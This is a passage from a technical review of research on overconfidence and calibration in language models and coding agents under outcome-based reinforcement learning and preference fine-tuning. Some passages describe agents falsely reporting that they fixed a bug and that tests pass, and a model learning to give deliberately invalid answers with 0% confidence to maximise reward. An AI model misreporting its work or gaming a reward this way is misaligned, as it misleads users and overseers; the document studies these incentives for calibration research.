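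The researchers also recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by fitting a curve that converts each one into a probability matching the observed success rate, which reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. This corrects the average level of the estimates but can't improve their order, so a reviewer with an AUROC of 0.58 would give most patches a probability near 35%. The ECE of 0.01 is also probably optimistic, because the success rate in a new set of 100 tasks would typically differ from 35% by about 5 points through chance alone, and ECE would usually be at least as large as that difference.

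Favoring their own work doesn't explain why models are overconfident. In a test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Some preference for GPT's patches was justified, since they worked more often.

The experiment shows that these agents were overconfident, but it can't show whether outcome-based reinforcement learning caused this, because it used finished commercial models and had no checkpoints from before that training. The estimates also came from a reviewer who hadn't seen the agent's work, so they may differ from what the agent itself would have told a user.

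### Confidence during a long task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran ten versions of OpenAI and Anthropic models as agents on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs. After each tool call, they asked the agent how likely it was to succeed within its limit of 70 calls.

All ten versions were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which helped distinguish success from failure. It then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, until their estimates distinguished the two less well than at the first step.

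The reasoning models' estimates were no better than those of the other models, and sometimes worse. The researchers had expected them to be better, because reasoning models' training should encourage them to notice mistakes and change course. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 ranked its tasks better at the end than at the start, but not significantly better with reasoning at the medium setting. Yoon and colleagues found that long reasoning helped on trivia questions, but that benefit didn't appear in this test of long coding tasks.

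Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend when a model judged an agent's work in progress.

| Model | After 25% of the steps | After 50% | After 75% | Finished patch | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so the growing doubt did little to predict which tasks would fail. Claude's estimate three quarters of the way through was 10 points too low, but its estimate for the finished patch was 34 points too high. The prompt for work in progress included a question about signs of confusion, while the ordinary review prompt simply contained the patch. An agent's apparent overconfidence therefore depends heavily on what it sees and how researchers phrase the question.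 A study of training's effect on overconfidence would need to keep both the same before and after training.

Agents don't always correct their estimates after seeing their own failures. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could solve half of them, and let the models see their earlier results. After eight contracts, every model still predicted more than 50% success. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, although its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate.

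The researchers conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their inflated estimates. This seems to conflict with Wang, Zhou and colleagues' finding that models often ignored their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer. The size of the penalty may explain the difference. Accepting a contract required only 50% confidence, so an overconfident model could accept nearly every contract and still act consistently with its estimates. At the penalties of 10 to 100 that Wang, Zhou and colleagues used, answering nearly everything is inconsistent with the models' estimates.

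Token probabilities are also weak predictors of an agent's success. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three small open models on tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. Token probabilities over a whole attempt predicted success with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.70. A probe that read the network's activations at each action reached 0.65 to 0.84, and beat token probabilities in all nine combinations of model and task. As in Cacioli's trivia experiment, the network contained information about its errors that its outputs didn't fully show.

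### One reward for a long series of actions

A coding agent may read files, edit them, run tests and edit again before it submits a patch. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores the whole attempt with a single reward at the end. Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, a successful attempt also reinforces a careless edit that happened to do no harm, and training may need many attempts to separate useful actions from irrelevant ones.

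The incentive to guess also applies to agents. An agent gets no reward for admitting that it can't find a bug, so it does better to submit a patch with a 5% chance of working.

Asking the user a question may also earn no reward if no one is there to answer it during training. This matters because an agent can be unsure what the user wants as well as how to do it. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a request for a shirt that doesn't mention size or colour. An agent could be sure that it can buy a shirt but not know which one the user wants. Matsnev tested five models on household and shopping tasks, half of them with missing details, and had the models rate the completeness of the request separately from their confidence in the next action. On the household tasks, this improved a combined measure of when to ask by 73%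 over a prompt for a single confidence figure. A better prompt can therefore restore some appropriate caution without further training.

The reward for a search agent usually depends on the answer in its last message, while the reward for a coding agent typically comes from tests that run on the changed files. In its final report, the coding agent might tell the user "I fixed the bug and all tests pass", or admit that it never ran the tests. Neither message changes the files, so both get the same reward.

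Honest reports of failure might seem to suffer from this, because they appear mostly in failed attempts, and training lowers the probability of everything in a failed attempt. On average, however, this effect cancels out. Suppose that after a failed attempt, an agent admits the failure 80% of the time and claims success 20% of the time. Whichever report it writes gets the same negative advantage. The resulting push against that report is proportional to the probability of the other one:

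push against admitting failure = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

push against claiming success = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The agent admits failure more often than it falsely claims success, but each admission produces a smaller update, so the total effects are equal. Training on this reward therefore doesn't teach the agent to hide failures in its report or to stop making false claims. An earlier habit of announcing success can persist through any number of training steps.

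As with stated confidence, this holds only for text after the last action that can affect the result, and training on the actions can still change the reports as a side effect.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) is the closest available test of stated confidence when the reward doesn't depend on its accuracy. The study trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. After every action, the agent had to state how likely it was to complete the task. In a control run, it was rewarded for completing the task and for writing the number in the right format, but the number's value didn't affect the reward.

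| Measure | Before training | After the control run |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20.1% | 18.8% |
| ECE over all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 |
| AUROC over the first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 |

The agent was overconfident before training and remained so. Before training, its confidence averaged 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. It completed 20.1% of tasks, but these successes made up a smaller share of steps because failed attempts ran longer.

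This run includes a control missing from Damani and colleagues' experiments, where the binary-reward models never practised stating confidence. Hathidara's agent practised at every step, and its calibration hardly changed, as one would expect if the reward does not depend on the stated confidence. But the agent also got no better at the tasks, so the training may have been too weak to reveal any side effects. It was a single run of 120 updates, each based on 24 attempts. A more informative test would use training that clearly raises the success rate, then compare the agent's stated confidence before and after training on the same tasks.

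## How preference training inflates confidence, and how the two causes differ

An answer checker gives the same reward whether a model writes "360 has 24 divisors" or "I think 360 has 24 divisors, but I may have miscounted". In preference fine-tuning, people or other models compare whole responses, so the hedge can determine which response they prefer. Researchers were reporting overconfidence after preference fine-tuning by 2022, and many released reasoning models have since been trained with both this method and outcome-based reinforcement learning.

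### From one comparison to a general habit

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two responses above and 60 of them choose the plain one. From many such choices, a reward model learns to give each response a score. The difference between two scores predicts which response people will choose:

chance that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A 60% chance corresponds to a difference of about 0.41. The language model then responds to new prompts, gets a score for each response, and learns to write the kind that scores well. Developers typically use PPO for this, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training continued until no further improvement was possible, it would change the balance between the two responses as follows:

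new ratio of A to B = old ratio × e^((score of A − score of B) / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model started out writing both responses equally often. With β = 1, after training it would write the plain one 60% of the time, as often as the annotators chose it. With β = 0.1, that would rise to 98%. DPO skips the reward model but leads to the same formula, so it can exaggerate a preference in the same way.

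*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) calls this exaggeration preference collapse, meaning that a model favours a response more strongly than people did. Real training runs stop before they reach the limit in the formula, but people's slight preference for plain statements can still become a strong tendency in the model.

An answer checker gives both responses a reward of 1, so the exponent is 0 and the ratio doesn't change. Hedges could then disappear only through drift or side effects.

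### What annotators and reward models favour

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this preference in four public datasets of compared responses. They searched the texts for strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They also gave a reward model trained on these datasets questions about capital cities and had it score openings such as "I think it's". In a separate experiment, 25 people saw similar openings from an imaginary AI assistant and decided whether to rely on its answer or look it up.

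| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Average reward score | People who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | – | – | 4.03 | about 90% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 | nearly 90% |
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 | about 10% |

Annotators were biased against doubt. Weakened texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Annotators didn't favour emphatic certainty, since strengtheners were slightly more common in rejected texts, and plain texts beat strengthened ones a little more often than they lost to them.

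The reward model's scores show a much larger gap. Under the formula above, a difference of 5.89 between plain and weakened wording corresponds to a 99.7% chance that people would choose the plain wording. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the reward model scored openings with no answer after them, which were probably rare in its training data. In the datasets, hedged texts may also have lost for other reasons, such as being less accurate. Still, the scores suggest that a reward model can turn a small human bias into a large one.

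The last column of the table matters because people trusted a plain statement about as much as an emphatic one. Training that only removes hedges would therefore make a model seem confident, even if it never wrote "certainly". Misplaced confidence also hurt players' later choices. In another version of the game, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and its wording was accurate in the other 30. Players made the right choice in 86% of those 30 rounds. When the five misleading answers were instead hedged but right, that figure was 98%.

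Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models also favour a high confidence figure. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the end of each response. Low figures were random whole numbers from 0 to 3 and high ones from 7 to 10. The researchers then made three comparisons:

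- the better response with a high figure against the same response with a low one
- the worse response with a high figure against the same response with a low one
- the better response with a low figure against the worse response with a high one

In the comparisons between identical responses, the reward models consistently scored the one with the high confidence figure above the one with the low figure, even when both were copies of the worse response. In the third comparison, they scored the worse response higher much more often than without any figures. All the reward models tested had this bias, to different degrees. It was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence figure.

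Scoring a good response higher for confidence is reasonable, and perhaps desirable, but the reward models didn't reverse this preference when the response was bad. The test used numbers, which rarely appear in ordinary preference data, so the reward models must have learned the bias from something more general, such as a dislike of expressed doubt.

### How much training on these scores raises stated confidence

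A biased reward model directly inflates stated confidence only if the responses it scores state a confidence level. When Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, no prompt in one run asked for a confidence figure. In another run, a quarter of the single-question prompts did, so the reward model's scores could depend on those figures.

The next table shows the paper's results for direct answers, averaged over six sets of questions. Average confidence is estimated as accuracy plus ECE, which is exact if the model was overconfident at every confidence level and slightly too high otherwise. The last two rows show results for the paper's proposed corrections.

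| Training | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 51% | 94.1% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| PPO, no requests for confidence | 54% | 95.2% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO, some requests for confidence | 54% | 99.7% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| The same, with a retrained reward model (PPO-M) | 54% | 91.9% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| The same, with an adjusted reward (PPO-C) | 54% | 86.9% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

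The third row is the best evidence that a reward model can reward sounding sure. Once the reward model's scores could depend on stated confidence, the model being trained came to state almost 100% confidence after nearly every answer, and its confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Without requests for confidence, average confidence rose by only about a point.

The same comparison on Mistral-7B gave a weaker result, with average confidence rising from 94.7% to 95.8% without requests and to 96.5% with them. That run used a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for drift, which may explain the weaker result.

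Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, raising ECE and lowering AUROC. But in their table for Llama3-8B, ECE fell in nine of twelve cases (six sets of questions, each with and without written reasoning). By the estimate used above, average confidence rose in all twelve, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, but accuracy usually rose more. As in outcome-based reinforcement learning, better answers can hide a rise in confidence.

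Most of the overconfidence was there before PPO began. The instruction-tuned model's stated confidence was already about 94%, while 51% of its answers were right. Preference fine-tuning made the overconfidence worse, but it can't have been the original cause in this model.

### Two ways to correct the reward

The first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on responses with numerical confidence ratings attached. The model is meant to score a high rating above a low one for responses that people chose, and the reverse for responses that they rejected. After retraining, it scored rejected responses higher when they came with a low rating.

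PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence figure, scores the bare response, and compares this score with a running average of earlier scores:

reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

If the running average is 1, a response that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 if it states 90% confidence and 1.8 if it states 20%. A response that scores −1 gets −2.6 if it states 90% confidence and 0.2 if it states 20%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the response scores above the average.

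Both corrections lowered ECE with little effect on response quality. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, ordinary PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. But AUROC hardly improved over ordinary PPO, so the models mainly learned to state lower confidence overall and didn't get much better at telling which answers were wrong.

Like the linear score described earlier, the PPO-C formula doesn't reward the model for stating an intermediate confidence such as 60%. The best figure is always 100% for a response expected to score above average and 0% for one expected to score below it. Both corrections also tie confidence to whether people would like a response rather than to whether it is true.

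A version of PPO-M for DPO improved discrimination more. On Mistral-7B, average AUROC for direct answers rose from 0.55 to 0.61 and ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.26. Further training with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without confidence scores, left AUROC at 0.54, so the comparisons between high and low scores seem to have caused the improvement.

### Token probabilities after preference fine-tuning

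The earliest reports of this problem concerned token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. Leng and colleagues cite that paper and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that models trained with RLHF tend to be overconfident, possibly because the training sharpens their output probabilities. Xiao and colleagues credit the GPT-4 report with the first observation that preference training damages the good calibration of pretrained models.

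Finished models can still do well by this measure. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested models on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam and found that GPT-4's answers were right 93% of the time when it gave them an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The severity of overconfidence therefore varies between chat models, but this comparison of two model generations doesn't show how RLHF changed either of them.

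If RLHF mostly sharpens probabilities, a simple adjustment called temperature scaling should undo much of the damage. It divides the model's raw scores for its options by a number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two options at 99% and 1%, a temperature of 2 gives 91% and 9%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Xiao and colleagues report that earlier studies consistently found temperature scaling to be the most effective method. But a single temperature lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help much if the model gives 99% to both.

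Another option is to ask the model how confident it is instead of using its token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on trivia, science questions and questions about common misconceptions. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with an ECE about half as large.

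This result is compatible with the finding that reward models inflate stated confidence. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in the same trained models, whereas Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after training. Preference fine-tuning could inflate both, but inflate token probabilities more.

Asking didn't help with the models Damani and colleagues trained on a binary reward, but those models were much smaller, so the difference may have little to do with the reward.

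### Repairs after training is finished

Developers often have only the finished chat model, so Xiao and colleagues looked for a fix that doesn't need earlier checkpoints. They measured confidence in multiple-choice answers as the probability of the chosen letter, relative to the other letters. They attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse carrying over from pairs of responses to answer options, so that the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter even when it is wrong.

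They repair this by fine-tuning the model on multiple-choice questions from a particular field, paired with the letters of the correct answers. One version also trains the model to predict the words of the question, to teach it more about the subject. Across several models, the full approach lowered ECE from between 14.2% and 20.1% to between 2.4% and 6.5%.

Training longer for accuracy can bring the overconfidence back. To correct this, the researchers group questions by the model's confidence, calculate the share of correct answers in each group, and train the model to move its confidence towards that share. They then repeat these steps with the updated model.

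According to their theory, perfect calibration is impossible above a certain accuracy. That can't be a strict limit for ECE on the chosen answer, because a developer could set the probability of every chosen option to the model's average accuracy and split the rest evenly among the other options. If accuracy is above chance, this would bring ECE to 0 without changing any answer. The trade-off may still describe what fine-tuning can achieve in practice.

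The repair needs questions with known answers, and it targets the probabilities of single letters, so it may not restore the hedges in a written response. Zhao and colleagues instead lowered stated confidence by shifting the activations of ten components while the model rated its answer. On PopQA, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 0.492 to 0.111.

### The two causes side by side

The table compares preference fine-tuning with outcome-based reinforcement learning that uses an ordinary answer checker.

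| | Preference fine-tuning | Outcome-based reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | People or models that compare whole responses, often through a reward model | A program that checks the final answer or runs tests |
| Does confident wording affect the reward? | Yes, it can | Usually not |
| Pressure on that wording | Direct: a response can win because it sounds sure | Indirect: drift, or side effects of training on the answers |
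| Abstention | Depends on what the judges favour | Earns no more than a wrong answer, so guessing pays |
| Readings of confidence that move | Stated confidence, hedges and token probabilities | Token probabilities and the choice to answer, with mixed results for stated confidence |
| Repairs | Correct the reward model's bias, adjust the temperature, or fine-tune on questions with known answers | Reward abstention on unanswerable questions, limit the concentration of probability, or score the stated confidence too |

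Two experiments described so far come close to testing whether the two causes differ in how directly they reward high confidence. When Leng and colleagues had a reward model score responses that included confidence figures, Llama3-8B's average confidence rose to nearly 100%. In Hathidara's control run, where the reward ignored the figures, calibration barely changed. We would expect these results if only the reward model rewards high figures, but the tasks and models were different, and Hathidara's training may have been too weak to change much.

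Preference fine-tuning can affect abstention and hedging differently. The annotators in Zhou and colleagues' datasets disliked hedges, but preference fine-tuning raised appropriate abstentions by 10 points in the Tülu 3 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. People may prefer a clear "there's no way to know" to a false answer, and still prefer "it's 24" to "I think it's 24".

### Where the contrast blurs

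Preference scores can concentrate probability on a favoured response, and repeated updates on a binary reward can concentrate it on a common correct one. Either could leave a model assigning 99% probability to a wrong answer, so high token probabilities are not enough to identify which kind of training produced them.

Answer checkers can also directly reward specific wording if they require an exact match, as in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA training, but only inside the answer tags.

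Reinforcement learning for reasoning models doesn't always rely on a checker. For Olmo 3's open-ended chat, for example, another language model scored the responses. A grader that takes the whole response as input could give confident wording higher scores, as a reward model does. That would depend on the grader's instructions and training, so researchers would need to test it with the kind of paired responses Leng and colleagues used.

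Preference data don't always reflect human taste. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, the preferred response was the one from the larger of two models, so whether training favoured more or fewer hedges would depend on which model hedged more.

Many released models have had both kinds of training, and the effects may build on each other. A model could learn to state 95% confidence during preference fine-tuning and keep doing so through outcome-based reinforcement learning, because a binary reward doesn't lower that figure. Someone who tested only the final model might attribute the overconfidence to the wrong stage. The order can also be reversed, as in DeepSeek-R1, where preference-based rewards came at the end and were among the last influences on the model's tone.

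### Both methods on one model

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. The data covered seven sets of questions. On sets with fixed options, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. On the rest, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The training data also included these yes-or-no questions.

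| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell with both and AUROC stayed about the same with GRPO. Most of the fall in ECE with GRPO came from higher accuracy. With DPO, AUROC fell by 0.021 on average, entirely because of GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average across the other six datasets barely changed.

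Supervised fine-tuning did much better, probably because it maximizes the log probability of the right reply to each yes-or-no question, and log probability is a strictly proper score. A right-or-wrong reward instead favours always giving the likelier reply, as in the earlier appendicitis example, so confidence should jump from near 0 to near 1 once the chance of being right passes 50%. Xie and colleagues observed a jump near that point on TriviaQA after both GRPO and DPO.

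Such extreme confidence values are less useful to developers. In one application, the model looked up a TriviaQA question only if its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the original model looked up from 25% to just 31%, because few of its confidence values lay between those thresholds. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model searched.

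This experiment compares algorithms more than sources of reward. Its DPO pairs each combined a correct answer with a wrong or empty one, so they didn't reflect any human preference for confident wording. According to Xie and colleagues, the starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the results can't show the effect of a first round of outcome-based training.

A cleaner test would begin with an instruction-tuned model that has had neither kind of training. Researchers would train separate copies on the same questions, with every response stating a confidence figure:

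- one copy with an ordinary reward model that scores the whole response
- one with the same reward model, but with hedges and confidence figures removed before scoring
- one with an answer checker
- two with both methods, in opposite orders

They would compare the copies at similar accuracy, on questions like those used in training and on unrelated factual questions. They would also have every copy rate the same set of right and wrong answers, to separate confidence from answer quality.

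If reward models directly reward sounding sure, confidence in the fixed answers should rise more in the first copy than in the second. If a binary reward has no hidden effect on tone, the third copy should give the fixed answers about the same confidence ratings as the starting model did, even if its token probabilities rise and it abstains less. The last two copies would show whether outcome-based training preserves the inflation from an earlier preference stage, and whether a later preference stage adds to it.

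## What happens when the reward also scores confidence

If a binary reward leaves a model overconfident because its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, then scoring that confidence should help. Several groups have tried this. Their experiments test the explanations given so far and have started a dispute over whether better calibration reduces accuracy.

### Correctness minus the Brier score

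Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a confidence figure, q. Its reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

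p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that the model does best by stating q = p, which earns p². The table gives the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% (the truth) | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

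A model could also get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. RLCR gives this a reward of 0, while an answer with probability p of being correct, stated with confidence p, has an expected reward of p². Answers that are more likely to be correct therefore still get more reward, but the increase depends on the starting probability. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while raising it from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03. A binary reward adds 0.10 in both cases.

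The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but it can't replace the Brier score here. With the log score, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model honestly reports 30% confidence, its expected reward is −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus for correctness can prevent this problem if the gap between the penalties for right and wrong answers is bounded. That gap is unbounded for the log score but bounded for the Brier score, for which a bonus of 1 is just enough.

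They tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five outcomes and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with the log score, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. When trained with RLCR, it made real predictions, with an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. The log score did not cause this problem on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07. The incentive to fail on purpose affects the model's behavior only if the model discovers that failing earns more reward.

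When the researchers removed the correctness term and rewarded only the Brier score, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 0. The model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

### Results on trained and untrained tasks

The next table compares the binary reward with RLCR for models built on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
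| HotpotQA | Six other question sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics sets | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other question sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

Including the model's stated confidence in the reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, it roughly halved the error, but confidence and accuracy still differed by more than 20 points.

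The ECE of 0.03 makes the model look better at telling right answers from wrong ones than it is. A model that stated 62% confidence after every HotpotQA answer would have an ECE of about 0 and a Brier score of 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, so much of the gain came from matching average confidence to average accuracy, and a smaller part from telling right answers from wrong ones.

The stated confidence scores also left out some available information. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge the binary-reward model's answers. On mathematics, this judge had an AUROC of 0.78, well above RLCR's 0.67. But using it requires running two large models, and its ECE on the untrained tasks was slightly higher than RLCR's.

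The size of the improvement depends on the starting model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.38 with the binary reward and 0.09 with RLCR, while Qwen3-8B had 0.36 and 0.23.

Another check used questions with only one right answer. If a model gives 24 in some attempts and 12 in others, its confidence in the two answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On other tasks they were too high, though lower than the binary-reward model's.

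### The reward or the written analysis

RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before it gives a confidence score. Long reasoning can by itself make these scores better calibrated, so Damani and colleagues tested both models with and without the analysis.

| Reward in training | Analysis at test time | Tokens per answer | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
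| Binary | No | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Binary | Yes | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the reward affected calibration far more than the analysis did. Switching from the binary reward to RLCR lowered ECE by 0.28 without the analysis and by 0.31 with it. Adding the analysis lowered ECE by 0.03 for the binary-reward model and by 0.06 for the RLCR model.

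But the researchers removed the analysis only at test time. The RLCR model had written one after every answer during training, and it may have learned something from doing so that it still used at test time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RLCR would work as well if the model also trained without the analysis.

The analysis contains useful information. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether answers were right, some on the binary-reward model's responses and others on RLCR responses with the confidence figure removed. Small classifiers did better with the RLCR responses. Classifiers with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either, presumably because they could find the weak points in a solution without the analysis.

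### The dispute over accuracy

Ma and colleagues tested RLCR on harder mathematics problems and found that it lowered accuracy. They proposed an alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO). Fan and colleagues later retested both methods, training each model three times with different random seeds. Both groups used Qwen3-8B. All ECE figures in the table are for stated confidence.

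| Tested by | Tasks | Accuracy: binary | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: DCPO | ECE: binary | ECE: RLCR | ECE: DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics (3 sets) | 72.9% | 72.7% | – | 0.26 | 0.10 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics (5 sets) | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics (7 sets) | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
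| Fan and colleagues | Code (4 sets) | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Two groups found that RLCR lowers accuracy on these tasks, so the loss is probably real, but its size is less certain. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the binary-reward model's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4% when it was also prompted for a confidence figure. RLCR's accuracy was 56.5%, only 0.9 points below the 57.4%.

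DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR in the second test, but its calibration did not hold up. Its ECE on mathematics was slightly higher than that of the binary-reward model, which was not trained for calibration.

The loss was largest on the hardest problems. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, RLCR nearly matched the binary reward on MATH-500 (90.2% against 90.4%) but fell behind on AIME24 (32.8% against 42.5%). Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so these figures are noisy, but they are consistent with the RLCR reward, which increases little as the model improves on problems it seldom solves.

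### The claimed gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues give a different explanation. They claim to prove that the change to a model that raises accuracy fastest points away from the change that improves calibration. Their proof considers a model's possible responses to one question. It assumes that the model's average confidence exceeds its accuracy and that right responses tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones. Under these assumptions, making right responses more common raises average confidence, but improving calibration requires lowering it.

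Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every right response and 70% in every wrong one, and half its responses are right. Its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 50%, a gap of 30 points. If training raises accuracy to 60% and changes nothing else, average confidence rises to 82%, but the gap shrinks to 22 points. Comparing the new confidence with the old accuracy would wrongly suggest that the gap had grown.

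The proof misses this because it holds the accuracy target fixed when it calculates how the calibration error changes. The paper itself defines that target as the model's current accuracy, which changes with the model. If calibration error is the squared gap, restoring the missing term gives

agreement between the two directions = 2 × (average confidence − accuracy) × (variance of correctness − covariance of correctness and confidence)

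A positive value means the two directions agree. The first bracket is positive for any overconfident model. The second is also positive, because confidence lies between 0 and 1, so it can't differ more between right and wrong responses than correctness does. So under the paper's own assumptions, improving accuracy also improves calibration.

The two terms of the RLCR reward can still conflict in particular cases. An attempt that is right with 20% confidence has a Brier score of 0.64, and one that is wrong with 10% confidence has a Brier score of 0.01, so the first does better on correctness but worse on the Brier score. Both terms are best for a right answer with 100% confidence, so the conflict disappears if the model learns to solve the problem. Damani and colleagues' theorem describes this best end point. A conflict during training doesn't contradict the theorem, but it could slow training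 or stop it short of that point.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the figure

A simpler explanation for the lost accuracy is that RLCR gives every token in an attempt the same reward. Suppose a third attempt at the same problem gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence. The three RLCR rewards are then 0.36, −0.01 and −0.81, where a binary reward would give 1, 0 and 0. The gap between the two wrong attempts (0.80) is larger than the gap between the right attempt and the cautious wrong one (0.37). The update therefore discourages the third attempt's reasoning far more than the second's, even if the two solutions are equally bad.

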